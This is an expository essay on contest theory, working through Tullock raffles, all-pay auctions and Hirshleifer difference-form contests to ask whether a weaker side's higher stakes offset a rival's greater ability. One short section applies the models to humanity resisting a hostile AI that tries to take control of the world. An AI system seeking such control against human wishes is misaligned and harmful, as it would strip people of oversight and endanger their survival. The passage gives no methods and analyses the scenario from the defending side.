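# Existential stakes and the discouragement of weaker contestants

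## What is the discouragement effect, and what would count as reversing it?

In economics, a contest is a competition in which each side commits resources, such as money or effort, that it cannot recover, in order to raise its chance of winning a prize. Lawsuits, election campaigns, patent races, lobbying, sport and war are all examples. Economists use contest theory, a branch of game theory, to predict how much each side will commit. One of its best-known results is that a side facing a much abler rival usually commits less than it would against an equal, because committing more would do so little to raise its chance of winning. The stronger side often commits less too, because it has less to fear. Economists call this the discouragement effect.

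Rivals can also differ in how much they have at stake. A tenant fighting eviction may have far more to lose than the company that owns the building, and a side with more to lose has more reason to spend. So lower ability can discourage the weaker side from spending while higher stakes encourage it, and it takes some arithmetic to find out which effect is larger.

### Effort, odds and ability

Economists use "effort" to mean whatever a side uses up in the contest, win or lose. In *Contest functions*, Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2013) treat effort in a war as the military capacity that each side brings to the battlefield, which is produced by labour and arms. In lobbying, effort ranges from hours spent with officials to grass-roots organising.

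The contest success function is the rule that turns both sides' efforts into each side's probability of winning. The simplest one works like a raffle: each side buys tickets, and one draw decides. March and Sahm (2016), in *Asymmetric Discouragement in Asymmetric Contests*, built exactly this in a laboratory. In their unequal sessions one player of each pair received one ticket per point spent, and the other received two. The second player was twice as able, in the sense that matters here. The ability ratio, A, is the number of units of the weaker side's effort that equal one unit of the stronger side's, so in that experiment A was 2. If the weaker side spends x and the stronger side spends y, then

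weaker side's chance of winning = x / (x + A·y)

When A is 10 and both sides spend 20, the weaker side holds 20 of the 220 tickets and wins about 9% of the time. A describes what a unit of effort achieves, so it would be 10 for an army whose soldiers were each as effective as ten of the enemy's. An army with ten times as many soldiers of the same quality has a different advantage, because it has more effort to spend.

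Because only the ratio of the two sides' effective efforts matters, economists call this a ratio-form contest, or a Tullock contest after Gordon Tullock. The general version raises both effective efforts, x and A·y, to a power r, which measures how decisive the contest is. Jia and colleagues explain that as r falls towards zero, the result becomes pure luck, and as r grows without limit, the side with the larger effective effort wins for certain. The raffle and all the numbers below use r = 1.

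### What a stake is

A contestant's stake, V, is the difference in value to it between winning and losing. The reason for using the difference is easiest to see by writing out what the contestant can expect:

expected result = value of losing + (chance of winning × gap between winning and losing) − cost of effort

The value of losing is part of that sum whatever the contestant does, so only the gap between the values of winning and losing can influence the choice of effort. Someone who stands to gain 100 and someone who stands to lose 100 therefore have the same stake and the same reason to spend. Baik (2016), in *Contests with Alternative Public-Good Prizes*, reaches the corresponding result for people who compete over which of two public projects a decision-maker will choose, where some may dislike one or both. Their efforts depend only on what he calls the valuation spread, the difference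 between the values each person places on the two outcomes.

The threat of death needs no special machinery, then. It enters as a large V, because losing is so much worse than winning. (Large, though not infinite: people accept small risks of death every day for money or convenience.)

V is measured in units of the contestant's own cost of effort. A stake of 100 means that the contestant would put in up to 100 units of effort to turn certain defeat into certain victory. This measure avoids comparing happiness between the two sides. If one side felt both the pleasure of winning and the pain of effort ten times as intensely, its V and its behaviour would stay the same. The stake ratio, v, is the weaker side's V divided by the stronger side's, so it compares how much effort each side would trade for victory.

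A contestant can have a large V because it values the prize highly or because its marginal cost of effort is low. Giebe and Gürtler (2024), in *Player strength and effort in contests*, treat these as equivalent ways of describing the same advantage. If two litigants care equally about the verdict, but an hour of legal work is half as great a sacrifice for one of them, that litigant's V is twice as large.

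Much of the literature calls the contestant with the larger V the stronger one. The question here would make no sense under that definition, so "weaker" below refers only to ability. *Asymmetries in Rent-Seeking* (Dari-Mattiacci, Langlais and colleagues, 2013) also separates ability from the value placed on the prize, calling them strength and motivation, and describes a balanced contest in which one player's strength exactly offsets the other's motivation. Baik's earlier *Effort levels in contests with two asymmetric players* makes the same distinction and finds that the weaker player tries harder than its rival, and becomes the more likely winner, if it values the prize highly enough relative to that rival.

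### Why both sides cut back

If two equally able rivals each have a stake of 100, each spends 25 in equilibrium, meaning that neither could do better by changing its own effort alone. One more unit of effort would raise a side's chance of winning from 50% to just under 51%. That increase is worth slightly less than the 1 it would spend, so it has no reason to add the unit.

Suppose instead that one rival is ten times as able and both stakes are still 100. If both went on spending 25, the weaker side would win 9% of the time. An extra unit of spending would cost it 1 but raise its chance by only a third of a percentage point, which is worth 0.33. Its best reply to a rival spending 25 is to spend nothing. The stronger side is overspending too, since an extra unit raises its 91% chance by only about a third of a point. It can save most of its money with little effect on its chances. But as the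 stronger side cuts its spending, a little effort becomes worthwhile again for the weaker one, and both end up spending about 8.3.

In March and Sahm's general formula for equal stakes, each side spends V multiplied by A/(A + 1)². The table applies this formula to a stake of 100. The last column shows the weaker side's average gain after subtracting what it spends.

| Ability ratio (A) | Effort of each side | Weaker side's chance of winning | Weaker side's average net gain |
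|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 50% | 25 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 33% | 11.1 |
| 10 | 8.3 | 9% | 0.8 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 1% | 0.01 |

Both sides spend the same amount in every row, so the stronger side's better odds come entirely from its ability. Effort falls slowly at first. A rival twice as able reduces spending by only a ninth, while a rival a hundred times as able leaves hardly any spending.

Drugov and Ryvkin (2020), in *Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests*, argue that the effect has no robust theoretical foundation. In the usual account, the underdog cuts back first and the favourite follows. Among the commonly used models, they find that only the ratio-form contest with unequal abilities, shown in the table, and its mathematical equivalents fit this account exactly. In a tournament they construct as a counterexample, a wider gap between the contestants raises the favourite's spending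 by more than it lowers the underdog's, so total spending rises.

Their criticism, however, concerns total effort, because the literature is mostly about whether an organiser should level the playing field to get more work out of everyone. The underdog in their counterexample still cuts back, and that is the part of the effect that matters for whether the weaker side keeps fighting.

Their other objection bears more directly on stakes. If one of two equally able rivals comes to value the prize at 200 instead of 100, the two become less alike, but their combined spending rises from 50 to about 67 under the formula Drugov and Ryvkin give for this case. We should therefore not expect unequal stakes to discourage effort in the same way as unequal ability. Chowdhury, Esteve-González and Mukherjee (2023) survey the field in *Heterogeneity, leveling the playing field, and affirmative action in contests*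 and also regard the fall in total effort as debatable, with mixed findings from experiments. In March and Sahm's own sessions, the weaker players cut back while the stronger ones barely did.

Discouragement can also develop between rivals who began as equals, because a side that loses the first rounds becomes the underdog and may stop trying. Konrad (2012), in *Dynamic Contests and the Discouragement Effect*, finds this pattern in races, tugs-of-war and elimination contests, and uses it to explain why contestants together often spend much less than the prize is worth. He adds that discouragement can lead to violent conflict in the early rounds, and also to long periods of peace.

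### Three things "reversal" could mean

Suppose the weaker side in the ten-to-one contest has a stake of 200, while the stronger side's stake stays at 100. The weaker side now spends about 28 and the stronger side about 14. Has the higher stake reversed the discouragement effect?

If reversing the discouragement effect means that the weaker side puts in more effort than its rival, the weaker side only needs a larger stake. Baik (2004) shows in *Two-Player Asymmetric Contests with Ratio-Form Contest Success Functions* that the two sides' efforts stand in the same ratio as their stakes, so a side with twice its rival's stake puts in twice the effort, however large the gap in ability.

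If reversing the discouragement effect means that the weaker side wins more often than not, the higher stake has not reversed it. The weaker side spends twice as much, but the stronger side has ten times the ability, so the weaker side's odds are two to ten, or one win in six. That is still better than the 9% it could expect with a stake of 100, so a higher stake can help the weaker side a good deal without making it the favourite.

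The remaining possibility is that the weaker side spends more than it would against an equal. It doesn't do so here, because two equal rivals with stakes of 200 would spend 50 each and the weaker side spends 28. That is more than the 25 that each of the equal rivals spent earlier, but their stakes were only 100. The higher stake has raised the weaker side's effort, while the gap in ability still reduces it.

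The meanings also differ when the stake is much larger. With a stake of 1,500, the weaker side spends about 360 to its rival's 24 and wins 60% of the time, but it still spends slightly less than the 375 it would spend against an equal. No contestant in the raffle spends more than a quarter of its stake, and it spends the full quarter only when the odds are even. By this measure, a higher stake can cancel the discouragement but cannot make the weaker side spend more than it would against an equal.

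"An equal" has to mean a rival with the same ability and the same stake. Against a rival with the same ability but only 100 at stake, a contestant with 1,500 at stake would do best to spend about 88 units. Comparing the 360 with that figure would exaggerate the contestant's resistance, because most of the difference comes from how little effort it takes to beat an opponent with so little at stake.

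From here on, a side "outspends" its rival if it puts in more effort than the rival does. It is "discouraged" if it puts in less effort than it would against an equal, and "favourite" means only that it has a better than even chance of winning.

### Humanity against a hostile AI

Suppose humanity is in conflict with a hostile AI, meaning an AI system that tries to take control of the world against human wishes. If the AI is far more able, A is large, and with equal stakes humanity would have little reason to spend much on resisting. But humanity would be defending its survival, which is about as large a stake as there is. Whether that would keep humanity fighting where a weaker side would otherwise give up, or even make humanity the favourite, depends on how large the gap in ability is and what the AI would stand to lose. It also depends on whether billions of people would together spend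 anything close to what survival is worth to them, and on how much they would have available to spend.

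## How much higher must the weaker side's stake be?

In the raffle form of a contest, the weaker side has an even chance of winning when its stake exceeds its rival's by the same factor as the rival's ability exceeds its own. Against a rival ten times as able, for example, it needs ten times as much at stake as its rival. This follows from calculating how much each side spends when both choose at the same time and each does the best it can against the other.

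### How each side chooses its effort

Let the stronger side's stake be V, so that the weaker side's stake is v·V. With efforts of x and y as before, the weaker side's chance of winning is

p = xʳ / (xʳ + (A·y)ʳ)

If the weaker side spends 1% more, its odds, p/(1 − p), rise by about r%, and its chance of winning, p, rises by about r·p(1 − p) percentage points. In an even raffle, its chance would rise from 50% to 50.25%. The product p(1 − p) is largest when p is 50% and shrinks towards zero as either side becomes sure of winning, so extra spending achieves little in a lopsided contest.

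The extra 1% of effort costs 1% of x. What it brings in is the rise in the chance of winning multiplied by the stake, v·V. The weaker side does best to keep adding effort until the gain no longer exceeds the cost, which happens at

x = r·v·V·p(1 − p)

The stronger side makes the same calculation with its own stake. If it spends 1% more, the weaker side's chance falls by the same r·p(1 − p) percentage points, so

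y = r·V·p(1 − p)

Dividing one equation by the other gives x/y = v, which is Baik's rule that efforts stand in the same ratio as stakes. Ability has dropped out, and it returns only in the odds:

weaker side's odds = p/(1 − p) = (x/(A·y))ʳ = (v/A)ʳ

The odds are even when v equals A, for any r. The value of r affects only how quickly the odds move away from even as v moves away from A.

The calculation so far shows only that neither side would gain from a small change in effort. A large change might still benefit one of them. The two sides cannot both settle on zero effort, because either could then win the prize for certain with the smallest effort. When r is 1 or less, each further unit of effort adds less to the chance of winning than the one before, so neither side can gain from a large change. For rivals with equal stakes, *Payoff Shares in Two-Player Contests* (Häfner and Nöldeke, 2016)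 proves that the solution holds as long as r is no greater than 1 divided by the favourite's chance of winning. Beyond that limit, the underdog would do better to make no effort.

The link between efforts and stakes doesn't depend on the raffle formula. In *The theory of contests*, Corchón proves it for any two-sided contest in which multiplying both efforts by the same number leaves the odds unchanged, provided that every unit of effort costs the same. If both sides raise their effort by 1% and the odds stay the same, one side's increase must cancel the other's. The last 1% of effort therefore adds the same amount to each side's probability of winning, and a side with twice as much at stake is willing to put in twice as much effort for it. This remains true however strongly the rules or the terrain favour one side.

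### A rival ten times as able

The table applies the formulas to a raffle (r = 1) in which the stronger side is ten times as able and has a stake of 100.

| Stake ratio (v) | Weaker side's stake | Weaker side spends | Stronger side spends | Weaker side's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 8.3 | 8.3 | 9% |
| 5 | 500 | 111 | 22 | 33% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 250 | 25 | 50% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 826 | 8.3 | 91% |
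| 1,000 | 100,000 | 980 | 1.0 | 99% |

The weaker side outspends its rival once v exceeds 1, but it becomes the favourite only when v exceeds A. With a stake five times its rival's, it spends five times as much but wins only one time in three.

At v = 10 the weaker side wins half the time but spends a quarter of its stake, so its average net gain is 250 out of a possible 1,000. In the raffle, a side's average net gain equals its stake multiplied by the square of its chance of winning. A free coin toss for the prize would be worth half the stake, which is more than the contest is worth to any side with less than a 71% chance. To prefer fighting to the coin toss, the weaker side in this example would need a stake about 24 times its rival's. Corchón derives the same condition for equally able rivals. In that case, a stake about 2.4 times the rival's is enough.

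As the weaker side's stake grows in the last rows of the table, its spending levels off, approaching but never passing 1,000, which is A times the rival's stake. If the weaker side did spend 1,000, the stronger side's first unit of effort, worth ten of the weaker side's, would give it roughly a 1% chance of winning. With a stake of 100, that chance is worth about 1, the same as the unit spent. The stronger side would then have no reason to spend anything, and the weaker side would have no reason to spend more. A contestant with an enormous stake can therefore drive an abler rival out of the contest, and the spending this takes depends on the rival's ability and stake.

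### When one side gets "hungrier"

Baik calls a contestant "hungrier" for the prize when its stake rises. His 1994 paper works out how both sides respond in a broad class of contests where the odds depend on ability and on an increasing function of each side's effort. The hungrier side always puts in more effort. Its opponent also puts in more until the odds are even, and less after that. The table shows this pattern, with the stronger side's effort rising from 8.3 to 25 and then falling to 1.

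The opponent's response changes direction because a favourite and an underdog react differently to a rival that tries harder. In the raffle, the stronger side's best reply to an effort of x is

y = √(x·V/A) − x/A

With V = 100 and A = 10, this reply grows as x rises to 250, where the odds are even, and then falls to zero at x = 1,000. While the stronger side is the favourite, it responds to more effort from its opponent by increasing its own, because its lead is worth defending. Once it is the underdog, more effort from its opponent makes its own effort less worthwhile, so it reduces it.

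It therefore matters whose stake rises. In the earlier example, doubling the weaker side's stake from 100 to 200 raised its effort from 8.3 to about 28 and the stronger side's from 8.3 to about 14. If the stronger side's stake doubles instead, its effort rises only to 9.1, while the weaker side's effort falls to 4.5 and its chance of winning drops from 9% to 5%. If both stakes double, both efforts double and the odds don't change, so in this model a conflict in which both sides have a great deal at stake takes more effort but doesn't give the weaker side a better chance of winning.

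Total effort is less predictable. Baik finds that as one side's stake grows, total effort rises until the odds are even and may then rise or fall. In the ten-to-one raffle, if the weaker side's stake is the one growing, total effort keeps rising, from 275 at even odds to 835 when v is 100. If the stronger side's stake is growing, total effort soon starts to fall, because the weaker side cuts its effort by more than the stronger side adds.

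A higher stake and greater ability improve the odds equally, but they affect spending differently. Suppose the weaker side, with a stake of 1,000 and spending of 250, has reached even odds against a rival ten times as able. Doubling either its stake or its ability would raise its chance of winning to 67%, but doubling its stake would raise its spending to 444, while doubling its ability would lower it to 222. Baik proves more generally that, starting from even odds, both sides spend less when either becomes more able.

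The formulas also limit how much of its stake a contestant will commit. Both sides spend the same fraction of their own stakes, r·p(1 − p), and Baik shows in his 2004 paper that this fraction never exceeds the underdog's chance of winning. A side with a 1% chance of survival won't commit more than 1% of what survival is worth to it, because it would then lose on average and would do better by spending nothing. That 1% could still be a great deal of effort if survival is worth enough. The same ceiling applies to the favourite, because it spends the same fraction of its own stake.

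### Where discouragement sets in

Even odds are also the only point at which the weaker side spends as much as it would against an equal, so this happens only when v equals A. It spends less if its stake is smaller, because it will probably lose, and also if its stake is larger, because it will probably win.

The next table isolates the effect of the rival's ability. It keeps the rival's stake at 100 and shows whether a weaker side would spend more or less if its rival were no abler than it is. The figures are calculated from the same formulas, for a weaker side with a stake of 100 and for one with a stake of 1,000.

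| Ability ratio (A) | Effort with a stake of 100 | Effort with a stake of 1,000 | Chance of winning with a stake of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 83 | 91% |
| 3 | 19 | 178 | 77% |
| 10 | 8.3 | 250 | 50% |
| 30 | 3.1 | 188 | 25% |
| 100 | 1.0 | 83 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 9.8 | 1% |

With equal stakes, the weaker side's effort falls as its rival becomes more able. When the weaker side has ten times as much at stake, its effort rises until the rival is ten times as able, then falls. Against an equally able rival with so little at stake, it would be a heavy favourite and could hold back. Up to that point, a more able rival makes the contest closer, so effort becomes more useful.

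The weaker side's effort returns to its starting level of 83 when the rival is a hundred (v squared) times as able. The contestant is then a ten-to-one underdog, having been a ten-to-one favourite when abilities were equal. The two contests are equally lopsided, so the same stake produces the same effort in both. In general, if A is between 1 and v squared, the weaker side spends more than it would against an equally able rival with the stakes unchanged.

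High stakes move the point at which discouragement sets in from A = 1 to A = v. Beyond that point, every further increase in the rival's ability still lowers the weaker side's effort. The weaker side can also make an unusually high effort and still be likely to lose. Against a rival 30 times as able, the contestant with 1,000 at stake puts in more than twice as much effort as it would against an equally able one, but it loses three times out of four.

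At very large gaps, the stake has a large effect on the weaker side's effort but a modest one on the result. When A is 1,000, raising the weaker side's stake from 100 to 1,000 increases its effort almost a hundredfold, but its chance of winning rises only from 0.1% to 1%. Effort grows so much because each percentage point of probability is worth ten times as much, and each 1% of extra effort also adds about ten times as much probability. Someone who saw only the increase in effort could easily overestimate how much the outcome had changed.

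### When matching the ability gap is not enough

The rule that v must equal A assumes that the thousandth unit of effort costs no more than the first. In practice, a side usually begins with the people and resources it can most easily spare, so later units cost more and a high stake draws out less extra effort. *Two-Stage Asymmetric Tullock Contests with Cost Shifters and Endogenous Continuation Decision* (2025) gives two-player formulas that correspond to a cost that grows with the square of effort. In these formulas, efforts are proportional to the square roots of the stakes. The weaker side's odds become √v/A, so it needs v to equal A² to have an even chance. Against a rival ten times as able, it would need a hundred times as much at stake, and against one a hundred times as able, ten thousand times as much.

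The answer also depends on what "abler" means. Dari-Mattiacci and colleagues model strength as an exponent on each side's effort instead of a multiplier, so the stronger side's advantage grows as both sides exert more effort. In their model, each side's effort is proportional to its exponent times its stake. When these products are equal, both sides exert equal effort, but the stronger side still wins more often. For example, if the weaker side has an exponent of 1 and a stake of 200, and the stronger side has an exponent of 2 and a stake of 100, their equations imply that each side's effort is about 13 and the stronger side wins 93% of the time. The weaker side would need a stake of 10,000 for even odds. Corchón's result doesn't apply to this model, because doubling both efforts changes the odds.

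A third contestant can make the weaker side give up altogether. In a two-sided raffle, both sides always spend something, however wide the gap between them. But suppose the weaker side faces two rivals who are also fighting each other, each ten times as able as it is and each with a stake of 100. If the weaker side stays out, the rivals spend 25 each, which together equals 500 units of the weaker side's effort. Its first unit would then give it about a 1 in 500 chance of winning, so entering is worthwhile only if its stake is above 500, five times that of each rival. This agrees with Corchón's general condition for which contestants take part.

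Finally, a higher stake can make up for the weaker side's lack of ability only if the loser cannot easily buy the prize from the winner afterwards. A tenant who loses an eviction case, for example, might still pay the owner for permission to stay. Losing then costs the tenant only that payment, and winning earns the owner the same amount. Dari-Mattiacci and colleagues show that both sides then fight as though the prize were worth its resale price, regardless of its value to each of them. The stake ratio falls to 1, and in the ten-to-one raffle the weaker side's chance of winning the contest returns to 9%.

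## Does the form of the conflict change the answer?

The weaker side needs A times its rival's stake for an even chance, whether the odds depend on the ratio of the two efforts or the gap between them. Below that stake, the form of the conflict matters a great deal. In some conflicts a higher stake steadily improves the weaker side's chances, and in others it has no effect until the stake passes a threshold.

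### How much room there is for luck

Suppose the stronger side is a hundred times as able and has a stake of 100, while the weaker side has a stake of 1,000. The weaker side's stake is 10 times as large, well short of the 100 times needed for even odds. The table shows what happens as r rises and the contest becomes more decisive. The all-pay auction is the extreme case, in which the larger effective effort always wins and both sides still lose the effort they spent.

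| Decisiveness (r) | Weaker side's average spending | Stronger side's average spending | How often the weaker side spends nothing | Weaker side's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 91 | 9.1 | never | 24% |
| 1 (raffle) | 83 | 8.3 | never | 9% |
| 1.5 | 53 | 5.3 | 84% of the time | 5.3% |
| 2 or more, and the all-pay auction | 50 | 5 | 90% of the time | 5% |

The weaker side wins more often when luck matters more. With equal stakes of 100, it would win 1% of the time in the raffle but 9% of the time at r = 0.5. In this example, halving r helps it as much as multiplying its stake by ten in the raffle, which also gives it a 9% chance.

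The lower rows need a different kind of solution. Up to r = 1, each side settles on one level of effort, which economists call a pure-strategy equilibrium. Above r = 1, small efforts achieve very little, and the weaker side has to choose between a serious effort and none. In this example, the limit Häfner and Nöldeke found is at about r = 1.08. Beyond it, any steady effort by the weaker side would cost more than its chance of winning is worth, so it would do better to stay out. But if it always stayed out, the stronger side would cut its spending to almost nothing, and then a modest attack would succeed.

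The way out of this circle is for the weaker side to choose at random whether to fight. At r = 1.5, the stronger side always spends 5.3. The weaker side usually spends nothing, but 16% of the time it spends a third of its stake, and it wins a third of those fights. Its average gain from fighting is therefore exactly zero, so it is willing to leave the choice to chance.

In the all-pay auction, both sides randomise. The weaker side would never spend more than its stake of 1,000, which has the same effect as only 10 units of the stronger side's effort, so the stronger side could guarantee victory by spending just over 10. In equilibrium, the stronger side spends a random amount between 0 and 10. The weaker side stays out 90% of the time and otherwise spends a random amount between 0 and 1,000. It has an even chance of winning when it enters, so it wins 5% of the time overall. In general, a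 weaker side whose stake ratio v is below A enters with probability v/A and wins with probability v/(2A).

These figures follow from results of Hillman and Riley (1989), restated in Kirkegaard (2010). *Incomplete Information and Rent Dissipation in Deterministic Contests*, the 2010 paper, also cites a finding by Alcalde and Dahm that any ratio-form contest with an r of 2 or more has an equilibrium with the same average spending as the all-pay auction. Most of the harm that decisiveness does to the underdog has therefore happened by the time r reaches 2. Even under a rule that the larger force always wins, the underdog has some chance, because it isn't worthwhile for the stronger side to spend the full 10 every time.

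In the standard all-pay auction, if one of two equal rivals comes to value the prize more, its own average spending stays the same and its opponent's falls. Kirkegaard shows that this result depends on each side knowing exactly what the prize is worth to the other. If each knows only the range of possible values, a small advantage for one side makes both spend more on average. But when the advantage becomes very large, the weaker side's average spending falls to zero in his model too.

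### When the gap in effort decides the outcome

In every contest so far, a side that spends nothing loses for certain if its opponent spends anything at all. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, considered this unrealistic for many wars. He also thought that extra troops should matter most when the two armies are about equal, whereas in the ratio form they matter most when a side is still behind. He proposed a difference-form contest, in which the odds depend on how far one side's effort exceeds the other's:

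a side's chance of winning = 1 / (1 + e^(−k × lead))

The lead is the side's effective effort minus its opponent's, and k measures how much each unit of lead matters. A side with no lead has a 50% chance of winning. If k is 0.04, the first unit of lead raises that chance by about one percentage point, and no unit raises it by more.

Hirshleifer expected the ratio form to suit clashes on an open battlefield, with full information and weapons that stay effective throughout. He thought the difference form fit better where there are refuges, information is poor, or the winning side becomes tired and distracted.

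His main example has two equally able sides with stakes of 400 and 100, and k = 0.04. The side with 400 at stake spends 65.8 and wins 93% of the time, while the other spends nothing. For the side with 100 at stake, the most effective unit of effort would raise its chance of winning by one percentage point. That gain is worth 1, exactly what the unit costs. Every other unit would add less, so it has no reason to spend anything. In the raffle, the same two sides would both fight, and the one with less at stake would win 20% of the time.

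Hirshleifer left out differences in ability, but *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest* (Ewerhart, 2021) shows how to include them. A side's effective stake is its stake multiplied by its ability and divided by its cost of effort. When effective stakes replace the original ones, the contest works as though both sides were equally able. V already measures the stake in units of effort, so it only needs to be multiplied by ability. If a side has a stake of 400 and its effort is one-tenth as effective as its rival's, its effective stake is 40.

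A side never gains by spending if its effective stake is 4/k or less, whatever its opponent does. With k = 0.04, that threshold is 100, so the side with an effective stake of 40 spends nothing. Its actual stake would have to exceed 1,000 before it could gain by spending.

A weaker side whose stake passes the threshold may still submit. A rival with 400 at stake will spend 65.8 even if nobody resists, and the weaker side would have to overtake that lead to make fighting worthwhile. By Ewerhart's equations, it submits until its own stake reaches about 1,370. Raising its stake from 400 to 1,300 would therefore not change its effort or its chance of winning, which would stay at 7%.

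Ewerhart finds that there is always exactly one equilibrium, which he classifies as peace, submission, insurgency or war. The next table gives an example of each when the stronger side is ten times as able as the weaker, again with k = 0.04.

| Stronger side's stake | Weaker side's stake | Outcome | Weaker side's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 400 | Peace: neither side spends anything | 50% |
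| 400 | 400 | Submission: the stronger side spends 66 and the weaker side nothing | 7% |
| 400 | 1,400 | Insurgency: the stronger side always spends 69, while the weaker side spends about 990 one time in 17 and otherwise nothing | 10% |
| 400 | 4,000 | War: both sides vary their effort unpredictably | 50% |
| 100 | 4,000 | Submission by the stronger side: the weaker side spends 658 and its rival nothing | 93% |

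In the fourth row, the weaker side still reaches even odds when its stake is A times its rival's. In the last row, the more able rival gives up altogether when the weaker side's stake is 40 times as large.

The weaker side has an even chance in the first row only because the formula gives two idle sides equal odds, however unequal their abilities. The model therefore doesn't fit a rival that would win without trying. Doubling both stakes also ends the peace. The stronger side begins to spend, the weaker side still doesn't, and the weaker side's chance drops from 50% to 15%. In a raffle, doubling both stakes would not change the odds.

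In Ewerhart's analysis, a conflict can also move from submission to insurgency and then to war if fighting becomes easier for the weaker side. He suggests the North American fur trade as a possible example, because it made firearms affordable for Native Americans. A higher stake for the weaker side works in the same direction. During an insurgency, it makes attacks larger and more frequent, while a higher stake for the stronger side makes them rarer but no smaller.

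### Does submission make sense when losing means death?

Hirshleifer observed that a nation might sensibly surrender even to an enemy it cannot appease, as long as it doesn't expect to lose everything. He thought that expectation reasonable because finding and seizing all the spoils takes resources, even for an unopposed conqueror. In his example, the side that submits keeps a 7% chance of winning. If the prize is survival, that is the chance that the attack fails even though no one resists, perhaps because some people are too hard to find.

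A side that faces death if it loses may still submit. Death is already counted in its stake, and if the side is weak enough, its effective stake can be below the threshold even when the stake itself is very large. Extra effort then improves its chance of survival by too little to be worthwhile.

It's a different matter if surrender makes death certain, because that changes the odds at zero effort. Suppose that a side which does nothing always dies, while the slightest resistance preserves the 7% chance. The weaker side would then resist, but only with the slightest effort, because further units are worth no more than before. The all-pay auction is harsher still. A side that stays out has no chance at all, and yet in the earlier example the weaker side stays out 90% of the time. (If the victor would spare those who surrender, the stake itself is smaller, since losing no longer means death.)

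A better reason to fight is that a side that is destroyed gets no benefit from what it saved. The standard model counts effort as an equal loss whether a side wins or loses. If the weaker side instead cares about what it spent only when it survives, it would no longer submit in the second row of the table, where both stakes are 400. It would spend about 130, a third of its stake. But the stronger side would raise its own spending from 66 to 79, just enough to keep the same lead, and the weaker side's chance of survival would still be 7%.

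### Who commits first

So far both sides have chosen their effort at the same time. Often, though, one side commits first, for instance by building fortifications, and the other sees this before it decides. *Contests with sequential moves* (2024) cites Linster's result that the order of moves does not change how much two equally matched players invest in a standard Tullock contest. For unequal players, Dixit's *Strategic Behavior in Contests* (1987) found that a favourite that can commit first spends more than it would if both chose at the same time, and that an underdog that can commit first spends less.

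Moving first can let the stronger side drive the weaker one out completely. In the raffle where the rival is a hundred times as able and has 100 at stake against the weaker side's 1,000, a rival that moves first does best to spend 10. That counts as 1,000 units of the weaker side's effort, so the weaker side's first unit would give it a chance of about one in a thousand. With 1,000 at stake, that chance is worth no more than the unit itself, so the weaker side gives up. If both had chosen together, it would have spent 83 and won 9% of the time. By the same reasoning, a stronger side that moves first can shut out its opponent whenever A is at least twice v.

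If the weaker side moves first, it spends only 0.25 and the stronger side responds with 4.75. The weaker side's chance of winning falls to 5%, but its average net gain rises from about 0.08 to 0.25 because it spends much less. The stronger side's average net gain also rises, from about 83 to 90, which is slightly more than it would get by moving first and shutting its opponent out.

This matters because contestants can often choose when to commit. In *Strategic Behavior in Contests*, a reprint of their comment on Dixit's article, Baik and Shogren (2008) question whether the favourite would want to move first. If the players choose the timing themselves, the underdog goes first and the favourite waits. Leininger reached the same conclusion, and *More on more efficient rent seeking and strategic behavior in contests* (1994), which summarises his theorems, adds that total spending is lower than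 when both move together. So where the weaker side can choose the timing, it moves first to signal restraint, and a larger stake leads to less spending than the simultaneous model predicts.

Laboratory evidence partly supports this. In Shogren and Baik (1992), *Favorites and Underdogs*, favourites who moved first spent more than in the simultaneous-move solution, and underdogs often chose their best reply. Total spending was significantly higher than in that solution.

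### Several fronts, or one battle after another

Few wars are decided by a single battle. *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players* (Fan, Kuang and Lu, 2026) models two sides that fight several battles at once and choose how much effort to put into each. When r is low enough, both sides spread their effort evenly, and each side's chance of winning any one battle is the same as if that battle were the only one. The rule for combining the battle results then determines who wins overall.

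Suppose there are three battles, the rival's advantage in ability is still ten times the weaker side's advantage in stakes, and r is a third, the largest value for which Fan and colleagues guarantee a stable solution in three battles under every rule they consider. The weaker side then wins any single battle 32% of the time. Its overall chance is 24% if it has to win a majority, 3% if it has to win all three, and 68% if a single victory is enough. The last rule makes it the favourite, with no change in ability or stakes. A side that is fighting to survive therefore has much better odds if one surviving refuge is enough than if a breach anywhere is fatal.

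Majority rule also makes the weaker side more likely to drop out. In a raffle (r = 1) with the same gap, the weaker side would use up 4.1% of its stake for a 2.3% chance of winning two battles out of three, so a steady effort on all three fronts cannot be an equilibrium. With more battles, luck evens out, and a side that is behind in each one becomes less likely to win most of them. Fan and colleagues show that if the prize is instead divided in proportion to the battles won, a stable solution exists for any number of battles and any gap in ability, as long as r is no more than 1.

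When battles follow one another, early defeats can discourage the loser, as Konrad found. Deng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests*, find that this happens even in a very long tug-of-war, where a side must build up a lead of a given size to win and a lead can always be reversed. Once the lead is large enough, the side that is behind gives up almost entirely, however far away the finish is. They attribute this to rules that count victories regardless of order, so that early successes never lose their value. Both sides stay motivated if the winner must win several battles in a row, or if a random event may return the contest to its starting point.

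A severe penalty for losing can also keep the trailing side in the fight. Gelder (2014), in *From Custer to Thermopylae*, studies races in which the loser pays a penalty and both sides care more about near outcomes than distant ones. The trailing side makes a last stand to avoid the penalty, and the leader defends its lead if it is threatened. Close races are common when the penalty is large compared with the prize, while one-sided victories occur when the prize is relatively large.

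Gelder's result qualifies the earlier point that a possible loss of 100 and a possible gain of 100 create the same incentive. That holds in a single contest, but in a drawn-out one, every battle that the trailing side wins also postpones the penalty, and a later penalty is less bad than an immediate one. Postponing a prize has no such benefit. The threat of death may therefore prolong resistance more than an equally large reward would.

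In *Dynamic behavior and player types in majoritarian multi-battle contests*, Gelder and Kovenock (2017) tested this by having people play such contests with and without a penalty for losing. The theory predicts last stands with the penalty and surrender without it. The overall results gave the theory mixed support. The evidence was clearer in individual play, where people tended to follow one of several distinct strategies.

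### Fights that destroy the prize

Fighting can also damage the prize. Betto and Thomas (2023), in *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Spillovers*, show that this can reverse the usual ranking of the contestants. In their example, two sides value the prize equally, and one has lower total costs at every level of effort that either would choose, but at high levels each extra unit of effort costs the other side less. If intense effort by one side does enough damage to the prize the other hopes to win, the side with higher total costs gains on average, while its rival only breaks even.

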